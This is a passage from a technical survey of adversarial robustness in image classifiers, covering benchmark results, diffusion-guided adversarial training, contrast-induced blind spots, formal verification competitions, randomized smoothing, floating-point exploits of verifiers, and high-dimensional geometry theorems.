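| Best without extra data, late 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Best with extra data, late 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
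| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | ViT-B/2 | 95.13% | 72.03% |

Bunzel notes that the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Either progress has slowed or researchers have stopped submitting their results, and the leaderboard alone doesn't show which.

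The method in the last row of the table uses a diffusion model's internal descriptions of pictures as well as the pictures it generates. The model builds these descriptions in order to remove noise. Huang and colleagues found that a simple classifier that took the descriptions as input resisted very small changes better than an ordinary network did, though it still needed adversarial training to be competitive. They therefore used the diffusion model to guide the training of a classifier.

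For each training picture, the program adds a little noise to the clean version, runs it through the diffusion model and records that model's internal description of the picture. It gives the attacked version to the classifier. A small network translates the classifier's internal description into the diffusion model's format, and a term added to the loss is lower when the two descriptions point in the same direction. The developer discards the diffusion model after training, so the finished classifier runs as fast as before.

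On CIFAR-10 without generated pictures, this raised one network's robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71% and its clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18%. With 20 million generated pictures, a similar network's robust accuracy rose only about half a point, from 67.31% to 67.86%. The two techniques use the same generator, so some overlap in their benefits is unsurprising. The gain with generated pictures was larger on ImageNet, where one network's robust accuracy rose from 54.34% to 56.42%.

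The researchers also tried a tutor that had learned to classify noisy pictures rather than clean them. Robust accuracy then fell to 62.62%, below the 63.35% the same network reached without a tutor. So it seems to matter that the tutor has learned to generate pictures.

### Digits with a little less contrast

The scores in the table are for test pictures from the same collection as the training pictures. Zhang and colleagues studied how a robust network performs on genuine pictures that differ slightly from those it trained on. They call a picture a "blind spot" if the network still labels it correctly but an attacker can easily alter it to fool the network.

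They took the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value. On ordinary test digits, their attack succeeded 9.7% of the time. They reduced the contrast of the digits by 10% and added a faint grey throughout. The digits stayed easy to read, and the classifier labelled 98.5% of them correctly, slightly more than before, but the attack now succeeded 93.65% of the time.

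Part of this increase could be an artifact of the fixed budget, which covers more of the difference between ink and paper when the ink is paler. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the attack with the budget reduced in proportion to the contrast, and it still succeeded on 82.5% of the images. When they reduced the contrast by 30% and added more grey, it succeeded on 99.95%, even with the smaller budget. On pictures of clothing, a milder alteration raised the success rate from 6.4% to 55.95%, again with a proportionally smaller budget.

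These results show that a good robustness score can apply to only a narrow range of images. Neither checking clean accuracy on the paler digits nor running the strongest available attack on the standard digits would have revealed the problem.

Zhang's explanation is that networks are less robust on pictures further from the training set. The researchers measured this distance by comparing a network's internal representation of each test picture with those of the five most similar training pictures. On digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded more often on the more distant pictures. But the attack also worked far better on the paler digits than on the originals, even though the paler ones were hardly any further from the training set. Either this measure misses whatever matters about contrast, or distance isn't the whole explanation.

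The researchers didn't run the contrast experiment on CIFAR-10, so the only evidence there is the correlation. They say about half of its test images are already in blind spots, but this figure seems to reflect how often attacks succeed, not a separate measurement of distance. The networks they tested also predate large synthetic datasets, which may leave fewer blind spots.

A developer could easily fix the contrast problem by training on digits of varying contrast. Zhang and colleagues accept that adding such data can remove some blind spots, but point out that nobody can list every possible variation.

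### Changes of another kind

The inner maximum in the training formula covers only the changes that the developer has specified. A network trained to resist L-infinity changes gains some resistance to L2 changes, but much less than one trained to resist L2 changes. Huang and colleagues report that Wang's large network, trained at 8/255 in L-infinity, is 69.78% accurate under the standard L2 budget of 0.5. The leading network on the L2 leaderboard reaches 87.28%.

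Improving a network's accuracy under one norm may not improve it under the other. Wang and colleagues' large network scored more than three points higher under L-infinity than a smaller one they trained on 20 million generated pictures, but half a point lower under L2. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues added generated pictures to the training of a ViT-B/16 network. Its L-infinity accuracy rose from 51.62% to 54.88%, but its accuracy under an L2 budget of 2 fell from 53.26% to 50.75%. Both figures rose for their other ImageNet network.

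Training against one kind of change sometimes gives almost no protection against another. Under an L2 budget, Andriushchenko and colleagues almost completely defeated the same digit classifier that Zhang and colleagues tested. Developers can include more kinds of change in the inner maximum, but only those they have thought of.

### The cost on ordinary pictures

Robust networks also make more mistakes on unattacked images than ordinary networks do. Papers on robustness seldom report the difference because they usually compare robust networks with each other. Bunzel compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the 98 networks robust at 8/255 had an average clean accuracy of 87.49%, while the best ordinary network had 99.50%. On ImageNet, the robust networks averaged 73.12%, and the best ordinary network had 91.00%.

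This comparison overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, because the best ordinary networks often have newer designs or have learned from huge extra datasets. Against ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the average loss was 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet. For about half of the 186 networks, Bunzel had no result for the exact design and used one for a related design.

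Losing a few points of accuracy can matter a great deal in practice. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% accuracy on ordinary pictures, so they make nearly 13 times as many mistakes as a network with 99.50% accuracy. A company that expects few attacks might reasonably decide that the added robustness isn't worth the extra mistakes.

Defenders of adversarial training can argue that it lowers clean accuracy less than it used to. Robust ImageNet networks trailed the best ordinary network by an average of 30 points in 2020 and less than 14 in 2024. On CIFAR-10, the average gap fell from about 15 points to about 8 over the same period. On each of the two leaderboards, one robust network beat the ordinary network of the same design by about 0.4 points. Extra training images have tended to raise both clean and robust accuracy, so much of the early loss probably came from having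 too few images.

This is a good reply, but the averages make it look slightly stronger than it is. The best accuracy for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has been 99.50% since 2020, so the robust networks have been catching up with networks that have almost no room to improve. The yearly averages also depend on which networks researchers submitted. In 2018 the CIFAR-10 gap was only 6.4 points, smaller than in 2024, because ordinary networks were worse then. Theorists have proved that some trade-off is unavoidable under certain assumptions, but we can't tell from these measurements whether real pictures meet those assumptions.

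### What generated pictures can't supply

It is hard to measure exactly how much generated pictures have improved robust accuracy, because networks and training methods improved at the same time. The WideResNet-70-16 design went from 57.14% without extra data in 2020 to 70.69% with 50 million generated pictures in 2023, but part of that gain came from better training methods. Huang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on ImageNet. They kept each network the same and added 4 million generated pictures, which raised robust accuracy by 4.9 points for one network and 3.3 for the other. On CIFAR-10, going from 1 million to 20 million generated pictures added about 4 points to one design, but that also involved six times as much training.

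These are real gains, and no other source of training pictures has produced gains as large without new photographs. But a generator trained on CIFAR-10 produces more pictures like those in CIFAR-10. If CIFAR-10 has no trucks in fog, the generator is unlikely to produce any. The generated pictures may also leave out some of the hard cases that CIFAR-10 does contain, since earlier work that Huang and colleagues cite found generated pictures easier to classify than real ones.

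The fitted formula gives a rough estimate of how much an imperfect generator lowers the predicted ceiling. With a perfect copy of CIFAR-10's pictures, that ceiling was about 90%. With the best generators that Bartoldson and colleagues had, the minimum loss rises from 0.48 to 0.56, which puts the ceiling at about 84%, however many pictures the developer generates. The exact numbers are no more reliable than the rest of that extrapolation, but they fit the idea that more pictures can't make up for the generator's errors.

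Even the perfect generator in this calculation would only produce images like those in the collection, so it would still miss paler digits or images from an unusual camera. A generator that had learned from billions of varied photographs could cover many more cases. A developer could ask it for trucks in fog, for example, but would first have to know that such images were missing.

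## Formal verification: proofs about a particular network

Attacks put an upper limit on a network's robust accuracy, and formal verification puts a lower limit on it. A verifier is a program that takes a trained network, one picture and a perturbation budget, and tries to prove that no allowed change to the picture alters its label. If y is the correct class and z_j(x′) is the score of class j for an altered picture x′, the verifier has to show that

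z_y(x′) − z_j(x′) > 0

for every other class j and every x′ within the budget. This difference is the correct class's lead over a rival. A run ends with a proof, with a counterexample (an allowed picture that the network gets wrong), or with no answer because time has run out.

For a linear classifier, the proof takes one line. The worst change lowers the score by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In the earlier example of a dog with a score of 0.5, that came to 0.96 at a budget of 8/255. At half that budget it comes to 0.48, so the score stays above zero. This proves, without testing any of them, that the classifier labels every image within 4/255 of the original as a dog.

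### Two neurons and a failed proof

Deep networks are harder because of the step that replaces negative results with zero. Its usual name is ReLU, so ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−3) is 0. Suppose that a small network's lead is

1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

and that the attacker can set x anywhere between −1 and 1. One of the two ReLUs is always zero, and the other equals the size of x. The lead is therefore 1.5 minus the size of x, which never falls below 0.5, and the label is safe.

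The simplest verifiers use interval bounds, which track only the lowest and highest value each number can take. Each ReLU here can be anything from 0 to 1. Subtracting the highest value of each gives 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, so the proof fails although the network is safe. The calculation allows both ReLUs to equal 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

The verifier can fix this by splitting the problem on the sign of x. If x is zero or more, ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so the lead is at least 0.5. If x is negative, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is at most 1, so the lead is again at least 0.5. The two cases cover every allowed input, which completes the proof.

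A neuron is undecided if the allowed changes can make its input either positive or negative. Each split on an undecided neuron doubles the number of cases, so k undecided neurons can give up to 2ᵏ cases. Each of the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance has only 300 neurons, but if all of them were undecided, there could be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### Why no known method is fast on every network

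Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. Part of the proof is easy, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. They also had to show that a fast verifier could solve other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

One such problem, 3-SAT, is a kind of logic puzzle. It has a number of yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false", and the question is whether any setting of the variables meets all the conditions. A network can represent the puzzle if each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The condition above becomes a neuron

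ReLU(1 − A − B − (1 − C))

which is zero if the condition holds and 1 if it doesn't. Two more neurons per variable check that its value is exactly 0 or 1 and nothing in between. For A, the difference ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1) is zero only at the two ends. The puzzle has a solution if some input makes all these quantities zero together. A verifier that could always find out quickly whether such an input exists would solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that any method can.

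The theorem is about the hardest cases, and many real ones are much easier. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of a yearly contest between verifiers. One problem set was 100 random 3-SAT puzzles written as networks, with up to 100 variables each. Four verifiers solved all of them within the limit of about 100 seconds each, although 100 variables have about 10³⁰ possible settings.

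The way a developer writes a network can affect how hard it is to verify as much as what the network computes. Since x equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), a developer could replace a plain number with two undecided neurons without changing the network's answers. Another set of problems in the competition used a tool that makes networks harder to verify in a similar way, by turning neurons that never switch into ones that can. The two best programs still solved all 120 problems, but the third-place program found only 70 of the 96 possible proofs.

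### Better bounds and fewer splits

The leading verifiers avoid most of the splitting by using better bounds. They enclose each undecided ReLU between two straight lines and carry those lines through the layers, instead of only a lowest and a highest value as interval bounds do. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these lines, the x cancels and leaves 1, so the lead in the first example is at least 0.5. This proof needs no split because the lines keep the information that both neurons depend on the same x.

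Straight lines aren't always enough. Suppose the lead is

0.6 − ReLU(x) + 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

with x again between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is 0.1, at x = 0.5. The verifier can use (x + 1)/2 as the upper line for ReLU(x). Below ReLU(x − 0.5) it can place any line a(x − 0.5) with a slope a between 0 and 1. The best slope is 0.25, and even that gives a lower bound of only −0.15, so the proof fails.

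Splitting on the sign of x solves the problem. If x is negative, both ReLUs are zero and the lead is 0.6. If x is positive, ReLU(x) is simply x, and a slope of 0.5 for the other line gives

0.6 − x + (x − 0.5) = 0.1

The verifier never had to split on the second neuron, even though it was still undecided.

This combination is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound and stops if it is above zero. Otherwise it splits one undecided neuron and repeats the calculation for each half, dropping every branch whose bound is above zero. In the worst case it must go through all 2ᵏ cases, but good bounds can remove huge numbers of them at once. The program α,β-CROWN works this way, running on a graphics processor and adjusting the slopes by gradient ascent. It won the competition described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner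 and colleagues, 2025), and won again in 2026.

Verifiers have become much better. Goodfellow and Papernot wrote in 2017 that verification was in its infancy, and that the designers of a first system, from 2010, had demonstrated it only on networks with fewer than a dozen hidden neurons. The original ACAS Xu proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three programs solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

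### What verifiers could decide in 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems, with time limits from 20 seconds to about 20 minutes. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (93.8%), finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results for some of the networks. The time limits are averages where the organisers set only a total.

| Networks | Weights | Input values | Time limit | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
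|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 8 minutes | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
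| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These shares aren't certified accuracies, because the people who proposed the problems chose the pictures. For the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet networks, they removed the pictures that could be proved safe with simple bounds, which makes the results look worse. They had also trained the networks with such bounds, and an ordinary network of the same size would probably be much harder to verify.

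The number of weights also doesn't predict difficulty well. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for VGG-16, the largest network in the table, but some of those problems let the attacker change only one pixel. The proposers had cut the vision transformers, a design common in current image models, down to two or three layers, but α,β-CROWN still left more than a third of their problems undecided at a budget of 1/255. No program proved any traffic-sign picture safe. The weights in the traffic-sign networks are almost all +1 or −1, and the rounding this requires may make the networks' outputs hard to bound.

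The competition also gives a rare check on attacks. An entry called SuperSimple looks for counterexamples with PGD, then tries straight-line bounds without any splitting. On the CIFAR-100 networks its attack found 33 counterexamples, as many as any other program. On Tiny ImageNet it found 35, compared with 39 for the best program. For these networks, plain PGD finds nearly all the errors that a search using much more computation can find, though there may be more errors among the undecided pictures.

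PGD did far worse on networks whose designers had hidden counterexamples from it. SuperSimple found no counterexamples in those networks, while α,β-CROWN found 45. A developer who relied on PGD alone would have had no evidence that the counterexamples existed.

### Certified accuracy beside attack results

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University supplied the competition with six networks trained to be easy to certify. Their training lowers both the loss on attacked pictures and the worst loss that interval bounds allow. He then ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test pictures for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture.

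| Data and L-infinity budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
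| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The last column adds the undecided pictures to the certified ones. The network misclassified every other picture, either unaltered or after a change that the verifier found. The robust accuracy of the narrower CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 therefore lies between 35.49% and 36.83%, a far tighter range than an attack alone could give.

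The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of at most 75.28% at the same budget and a clean accuracy of 93.6%. Even the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 scored 44.04% under attack, with a clean accuracy of 87.14%. Better attacks are very unlikely to lower the leading network's robust accuracy to 37%. Developers currently have to choose between a network that is probably more robust and one whose lower robustness is almost exactly known.

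The verifier settled nearly every picture for the networks at 8/255, so the gap exists because those networks really are easier to fool, not because the proofs are weak. This is probably because interval bounds are so loose that training has to simplify the network a great deal before the bounds become useful, and the simpler network also labels ordinary pictures less well.

Computing time is the main obstacle at smaller budgets. The wide network at 2/255 has a lower certified accuracy than the narrow one, but it has more than twice as many undecided pictures, so it could be the more robust of the two. Across the six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs reached the time limit without an answer, which took nearly 35 days of computing.

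Settling the undecided pictures could also test a theoretical claim. Zhang and Sun calculated a ceiling of 67.49% on CIFAR-10 and compared it with published results at 2/255. The narrow network's certified accuracy is less than two points below that ceiling. If a faster verifier proved about 150 of the network's 658 undecided pictures safe, its certified accuracy would exceed the ceiling, and the estimate behind the ceiling would have to be wrong.

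### Proof by noise and voting

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided the analysis of neurons altogether. They surround the network with a voting step. A program makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, runs the network on all of them and outputs the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the winning label has a probability p above one half, no change with an L2 size smaller than

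R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the outcome of the vote. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. For p = 0.99 it is 2.326, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius R is 1.16.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at a distance d from the picture. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary can carry a copy across, and that part has standard deviation σ however many pixels the picture has. The share of copies that keep the label "dog" is therefore Φ(d/σ), where Φ(t) is the share of the standard bell curve below t. Setting this share equal to p gives d = σ · Φ⁻¹(p), which is how far an attacker must move the picture to produce a tie. By the theorem, no other arrangement of the network's errors with the same p lets an attacker succeed with a smaller change.

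Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the developer estimates it from a sample, and every certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the 3/N rule gives a p of at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, and a radius of 1.37. With 100,000 copies that all receive the same label, the radius rises only to about 2.0. More confidence requires either a smaller radius or more copies.

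The method works for a network of any size or design, but if the attacker may change every value, the same L2 radius covers a smaller change per value in larger pictures. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by ε gives a change with an L2 size of about 55ε, so a radius of 1.16 covers changes of up to 5 steps out of 255 per value. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so the same radius doesn't cover a change of even one step to every value.

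A noise level of 0.5 is also half of the full brightness range, and the network has to recognise pictures through it. Less noise makes the pictures clearer but shrinks the radius for the same p. The guarantee applies only to the vote, and the network inside may be as easy to fool as before. A developer who leaves out the voting step to save time therefore loses the proof.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

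Most proofs treat the network's calculations as exact, but computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 100,000,000 + 1 comes out as 100,000,000, so computing 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right gives 0, while subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point rounding errors can invalidate proofs in practice. For a network that other people had trained, they efficiently found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also built networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results. Both verifiers had ignored rounding or modelled it inaccurately.

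A developer could reduce this risk in an honestly trained network by requiring the lead to stay above a small margin instead of just above zero, but this doesn't protect against someone who builds the network to deceive. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes small "detector" neurons that respond to the precision of the computer's arithmetic or the order of its additions, much as the sum above does. A method from Zombori and colleagues (2021) can insert these neurons into any network, where they switch on whatever behaviour the attacker wants. The network can then pass verification but misbehave on the machine where it is deployed. This is a risk mainly for people who verify networks they got from someone else.

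The competition's organisers have also had to deal with rounding. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance, so one program could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 they required counterexamples to lie exactly within the allowed inputs and ran every one on the same version of the same software. They acknowledge that a result very close to the boundary could still differ on another system.

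Working with whole numbers, or with a fixed number of decimal places, can remove much of this uncertainty, and there is also a theoretical reason to prefer it. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) proves that no algorithm can correctly solve most classification problems on real numbers with unlimited decimals, because a program may never be able to determine which side of a boundary a number lies on, however many digits it reads. This problem does not arise when the inputs come from a fixed grid of values, as the bytes of a digital picture do. But the paper also shows that no algorithm can determine which grid values faithfully represent the original problem.

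Verifiers can also contain bugs. A counterexample is easy to check, but a claimed proof may depend on millions of intermediate results that nobody looks at. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues penalised eight of the thirteen programs at least once for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample. One program received 955 penalties, at least partly because a late bug spoiled the counterexamples it wrote out. α,β-CROWN received one penalty, and the second-placed program, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, received none.

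A lack of penalties is weak evidence that a verifier's proofs are correct when no one knows the right answers. On the small vision transformers, a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 pictures, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for only 123. ACT may use a better method. But it received ten penalties on other problems, and the proposers had removed the transformer pictures for which an attack had succeeded, so a false proof there would probably have gone unnoticed, as the proposers warn. The organisers hope eventually to require every verifier to write out its proof in a form that a separate program can check.

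### No formula for a cat

Even a correct proof covers only the property someone wrote down. For aircraft collision avoidance, an engineer can state a requirement directly by specifying ranges of distance, angle and speed and the advice the network must give within them. In one set of competition problems, the verifier must determine whether a control system stays safe in every state within its limits. These systems have between two and six inputs, and α,β-CROWN decided all 12 problems, half of them with proofs. With so few inputs, a developer could also round their values and test every combination.

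No one has written a similar definition of "a picture of a cat", so a verifier starts from a photograph that a person has labelled and proves that the network gives the same label to every image within the budget. Each proof is for one photograph and does not cover the same cat photographed from another angle.

Goodfellow and Papernot compare this with ordinary software. A compiler, which translates programs into machine code, has undefined behaviour for some inputs, but its developers can say which ones. Developers of image classifiers have no rule for identifying such inputs.

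Researchers have tried to describe more natural changes. The MetaRoom problems in the competition concern a robot's camera that moves slightly indoors. For each scene, the proposers worked out the range of values each pixel takes during the movement, and asked for a proof covering all combinations of those values. The best programs decided 99 of the 100 problems, proving 93 and finding counterexamples for six. But the movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. The ranges also include combinations of pixel values that no camera position would produce, so a counterexample may be an image the robot could never see.

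Another approach uses a generative model to define the allowed pictures. In one set of problems, a generator produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier has to prove that a classifier labels all the versions in a given range correctly. Six programs settled all 72 problems, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples. This approach can handle slant, which a norm budget describes badly. But the generator that replaces the missing definition is itself a network and may have errors. The proof covers only the slanted digits it produces, and only ordinary testing can show how closely those match the digits that people write.

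### What a proof can do that a test can't

Despite these limits, a sound proof excludes every blind spot within the stated region, which no other method does. At 8/255, Kaulen's narrower CIFAR-10 network has proofs for 3,549 test pictures. Each proof covers all of the roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ images allowed for its picture, far more than any test could check.

Better attacks can't overturn a correct proof, though they have overturned many published test results. The certified accuracy of a fixed network can only rise, as faster verifiers complete proofs for more pictures. Retraining the network voids both its proofs and its test results.

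A proof can also protect pictures that nobody had seen when the network was built. A theorem confirms that certificates for a test set need not carry over to new pictures, but a developer can run the verifier on each new picture. Suppose an attacker alters a picture by at most ε and submits the result. If the verifier proves that the network gives the same label to every picture within ε of the submitted one, then the network gives the original that label too, so the alteration didn't change the label. This check requires neither the original picture nor the correct label.

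Such a system would have to refuse a picture, or pass it to a person, whenever the proof failed. The best programs can take minutes per picture, and voting with noise takes thousands of runs of the network. At 8/255, the better of Kaulen's two CIFAR-10 networks would give a correct and proven label for only about 35% of ordinary test pictures. That may be acceptable where a wrong answer is very serious and a person can handle the rest, but a self-driving car couldn't wait for a person to check roughly two out of every three pictures.

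## Theorems: when blind spots are unavoidable, and when they are not

A verifier's proof covers one trained network, while some theorems cover every possible classifier for a given task, but only if the data meet certain assumptions. Most of these theorems rely on concentration of measure, a geometric effect in spaces with many dimensions. If points are spread evenly through such a space and a boundary cuts it in half, nearly all of the points lie close to the boundary.

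### Nearly every point is near the equator

Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, work through the simplest case. Suppose that every picture is a point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, and that the points are spread evenly over it. Points in the northern half, where the first coordinate x₁ is above zero, are dogs, and points in the southern half are cats. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1:

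x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ² = 1

No coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/n. Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity that is never negative can be large: the chance that it reaches a is at most its average divided by a. Setting a to 1/√n gives

P(x₁² ≥ 1/√n) ≤ (1/n) / (1/√n) = 1/√n

So all but a fraction 1/√n of the points have x₁ between −n^(−1/4) and n^(−1/4). For a standard ImageNet input, with n = 150,528, more than 99.7% of the points lie within about 0.051 of the equator's plane. Two random points on the sphere are usually about 1.41 apart, so almost every dog is far closer to the border than to other dogs. On an ordinary globe, with n = 3, only about 5% of the points are that close to the equator's plane.

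The points are more concentrated than Markov's inequality shows. For large n, x₁ nearly follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n, or 0.0026 here, so 99.7% of the points have x₁ within about 0.008 of zero.

### Whether crossing a true boundary is an error

A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ labels every point correctly, yet an attacker can change nearly any label with a tiny push. A push that changes the sign of x₁ also changes the point's true class, for example from dog to cat, so the classifier is right to change its answer.

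*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives three definitions of an adversarial example. "Prediction change" counts any altered picture that gets a new label. "Corrupted instance" requires the new label to differ from the correct label of the original picture. "Error region" requires the classifier to be wrong about the altered picture. The perfect equator classifier is vulnerable under the first two definitions but can't be under the third.

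For photographs and very small changes, the three definitions mostly agree, because a dog altered by a few grey levels is still a dog. They can disagree in a theorem, where the true boundary may lie very close to the data. If an adversarial example must be a changed picture that a person would still label as before, the equator classifier has none, because the small changes that alter its output also alter the correct label.

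A classifier that is accurate but not perfect has blind spots here. If its border is tilted slightly away from the equator, it mislabels the thin strip between the border and the equator, and almost every point on the sphere is close to that strip.

### A gap between the classes

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, avoided the problem of the true boundary by leaving a gap between the two classes. One class is a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and the other is a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. A simple rule classifies every point on the two spheres correctly by checking whether its distance from the centre is more or less than 1.15. Moving a point by less than 0.15 cannot make the rule misclassify it.

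The researchers trained an ordinary ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, then tested it on 20 million more and found no errors. They then attacked it with PGD, moving each point back onto its own sphere after every step so that its correct label couldn't change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

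They also proved a limit that applies to any classifier for this task. If it gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the bell-curve function used in randomized smoothing. The proof rests on an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shapes have the least surroundings. Errors are furthest from the other points when they all sit together in a round cap. In 500 dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the sphere starts only 0.10 above the equator, where most of the points are.

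To double that distance, a developer would have to cut the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000. Even at an error rate of 10⁻²⁰, which no random test could detect, the average distance to an error couldn't exceed about 0.4.

The limit does not apply to a network that makes no errors, and Gilmer and colleagues trained one. It squares its inputs instead of using ReLU, so its decision boundary is a stretched sphere described by 500 coefficients. If all of them lie between 0.59 and 1, the network makes no mistakes. Training on 50 million points brought every coefficient into this range. When trained on only one million, the network also made no errors on 20 million random points, but 325 coefficients were out of range (a caption in the paper gives 394). The high and low coefficients average out for a random point, but an attacker can cause an error by moving the point along a single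 axis whose coefficient is out of range.

The theorem links robustness to the error rate for points spread evenly over a sphere, and photographs aren't spread that way. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe this work as showing that adversarial examples exist even for an optimal classifier, but the network with no errors is a counterexample.

### Pictures from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, used a more realistic source of pictures. A generative model takes d random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve, and turns them into an image. They assumed that the model is smooth. In the simplest version, moving the random numbers by a distance t moves the picture by at most Lt, for some constant L. If no class contains more than half of the pictures, then for any classifier the share of pictures whose label can be changed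 by an alteration of size η or less is at least

1 − √(π/2) · e^(−(η/L)²/2)

With η = 2L, this comes to 83%. Whether a change of size 2L is small depends on d. If the pictures are scaled to have the same average length as the lists of random numbers, that length is about √d. With L = 1, the change is then 20% of that length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000.

The theorem may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If two classifiers disagree on at most 5% of the pictures and no class is too common, then for at least 73% of the pictures, a single change of size 2L or less alters both classifiers' labels.

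A person who labels pictures is also a classifier, so the theorem would apply to people. Fawzi and colleagues accept this and conclude that either small changes to natural images can fool people too, or a smooth generator with many random inputs can't be a correct description of natural images. The second seems more likely, at least for the small changes used in standard tests. A smooth generator that can produce pictures of both dogs and trucks must also produce a continuous series of pictures between them, which cameras don't produce.

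Their paper also contains a positive result. A classifier that resists every change smaller than r leading to another picture the generator could have produced can be turned into one that resists every change smaller than r/2, including changes that lead to unnatural pictures. The new classifier finds the generated picture closest to its input and labels that instead. If an attacker has moved a generated picture by less than r/2, the closest generated picture is also less than r/2 from the altered one, so it is less than r from the original and has the same label. Purification with diffusion models follows a similar idea but only approximates this search.

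### How much of the space a class fills

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, made no assumption about a generator. They treated a picture as a point in a cube with n dimensions, where every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. Their result depends on how concentrated a class is. Let U be the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube, where pure random static has a density of 1 everywhere. A class confined to a thousandth of the cube has a U of at least 1,000. For any classifier that assigns at most half of the cube to this class, the share of the class's pictures that are either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of another label is at least

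1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

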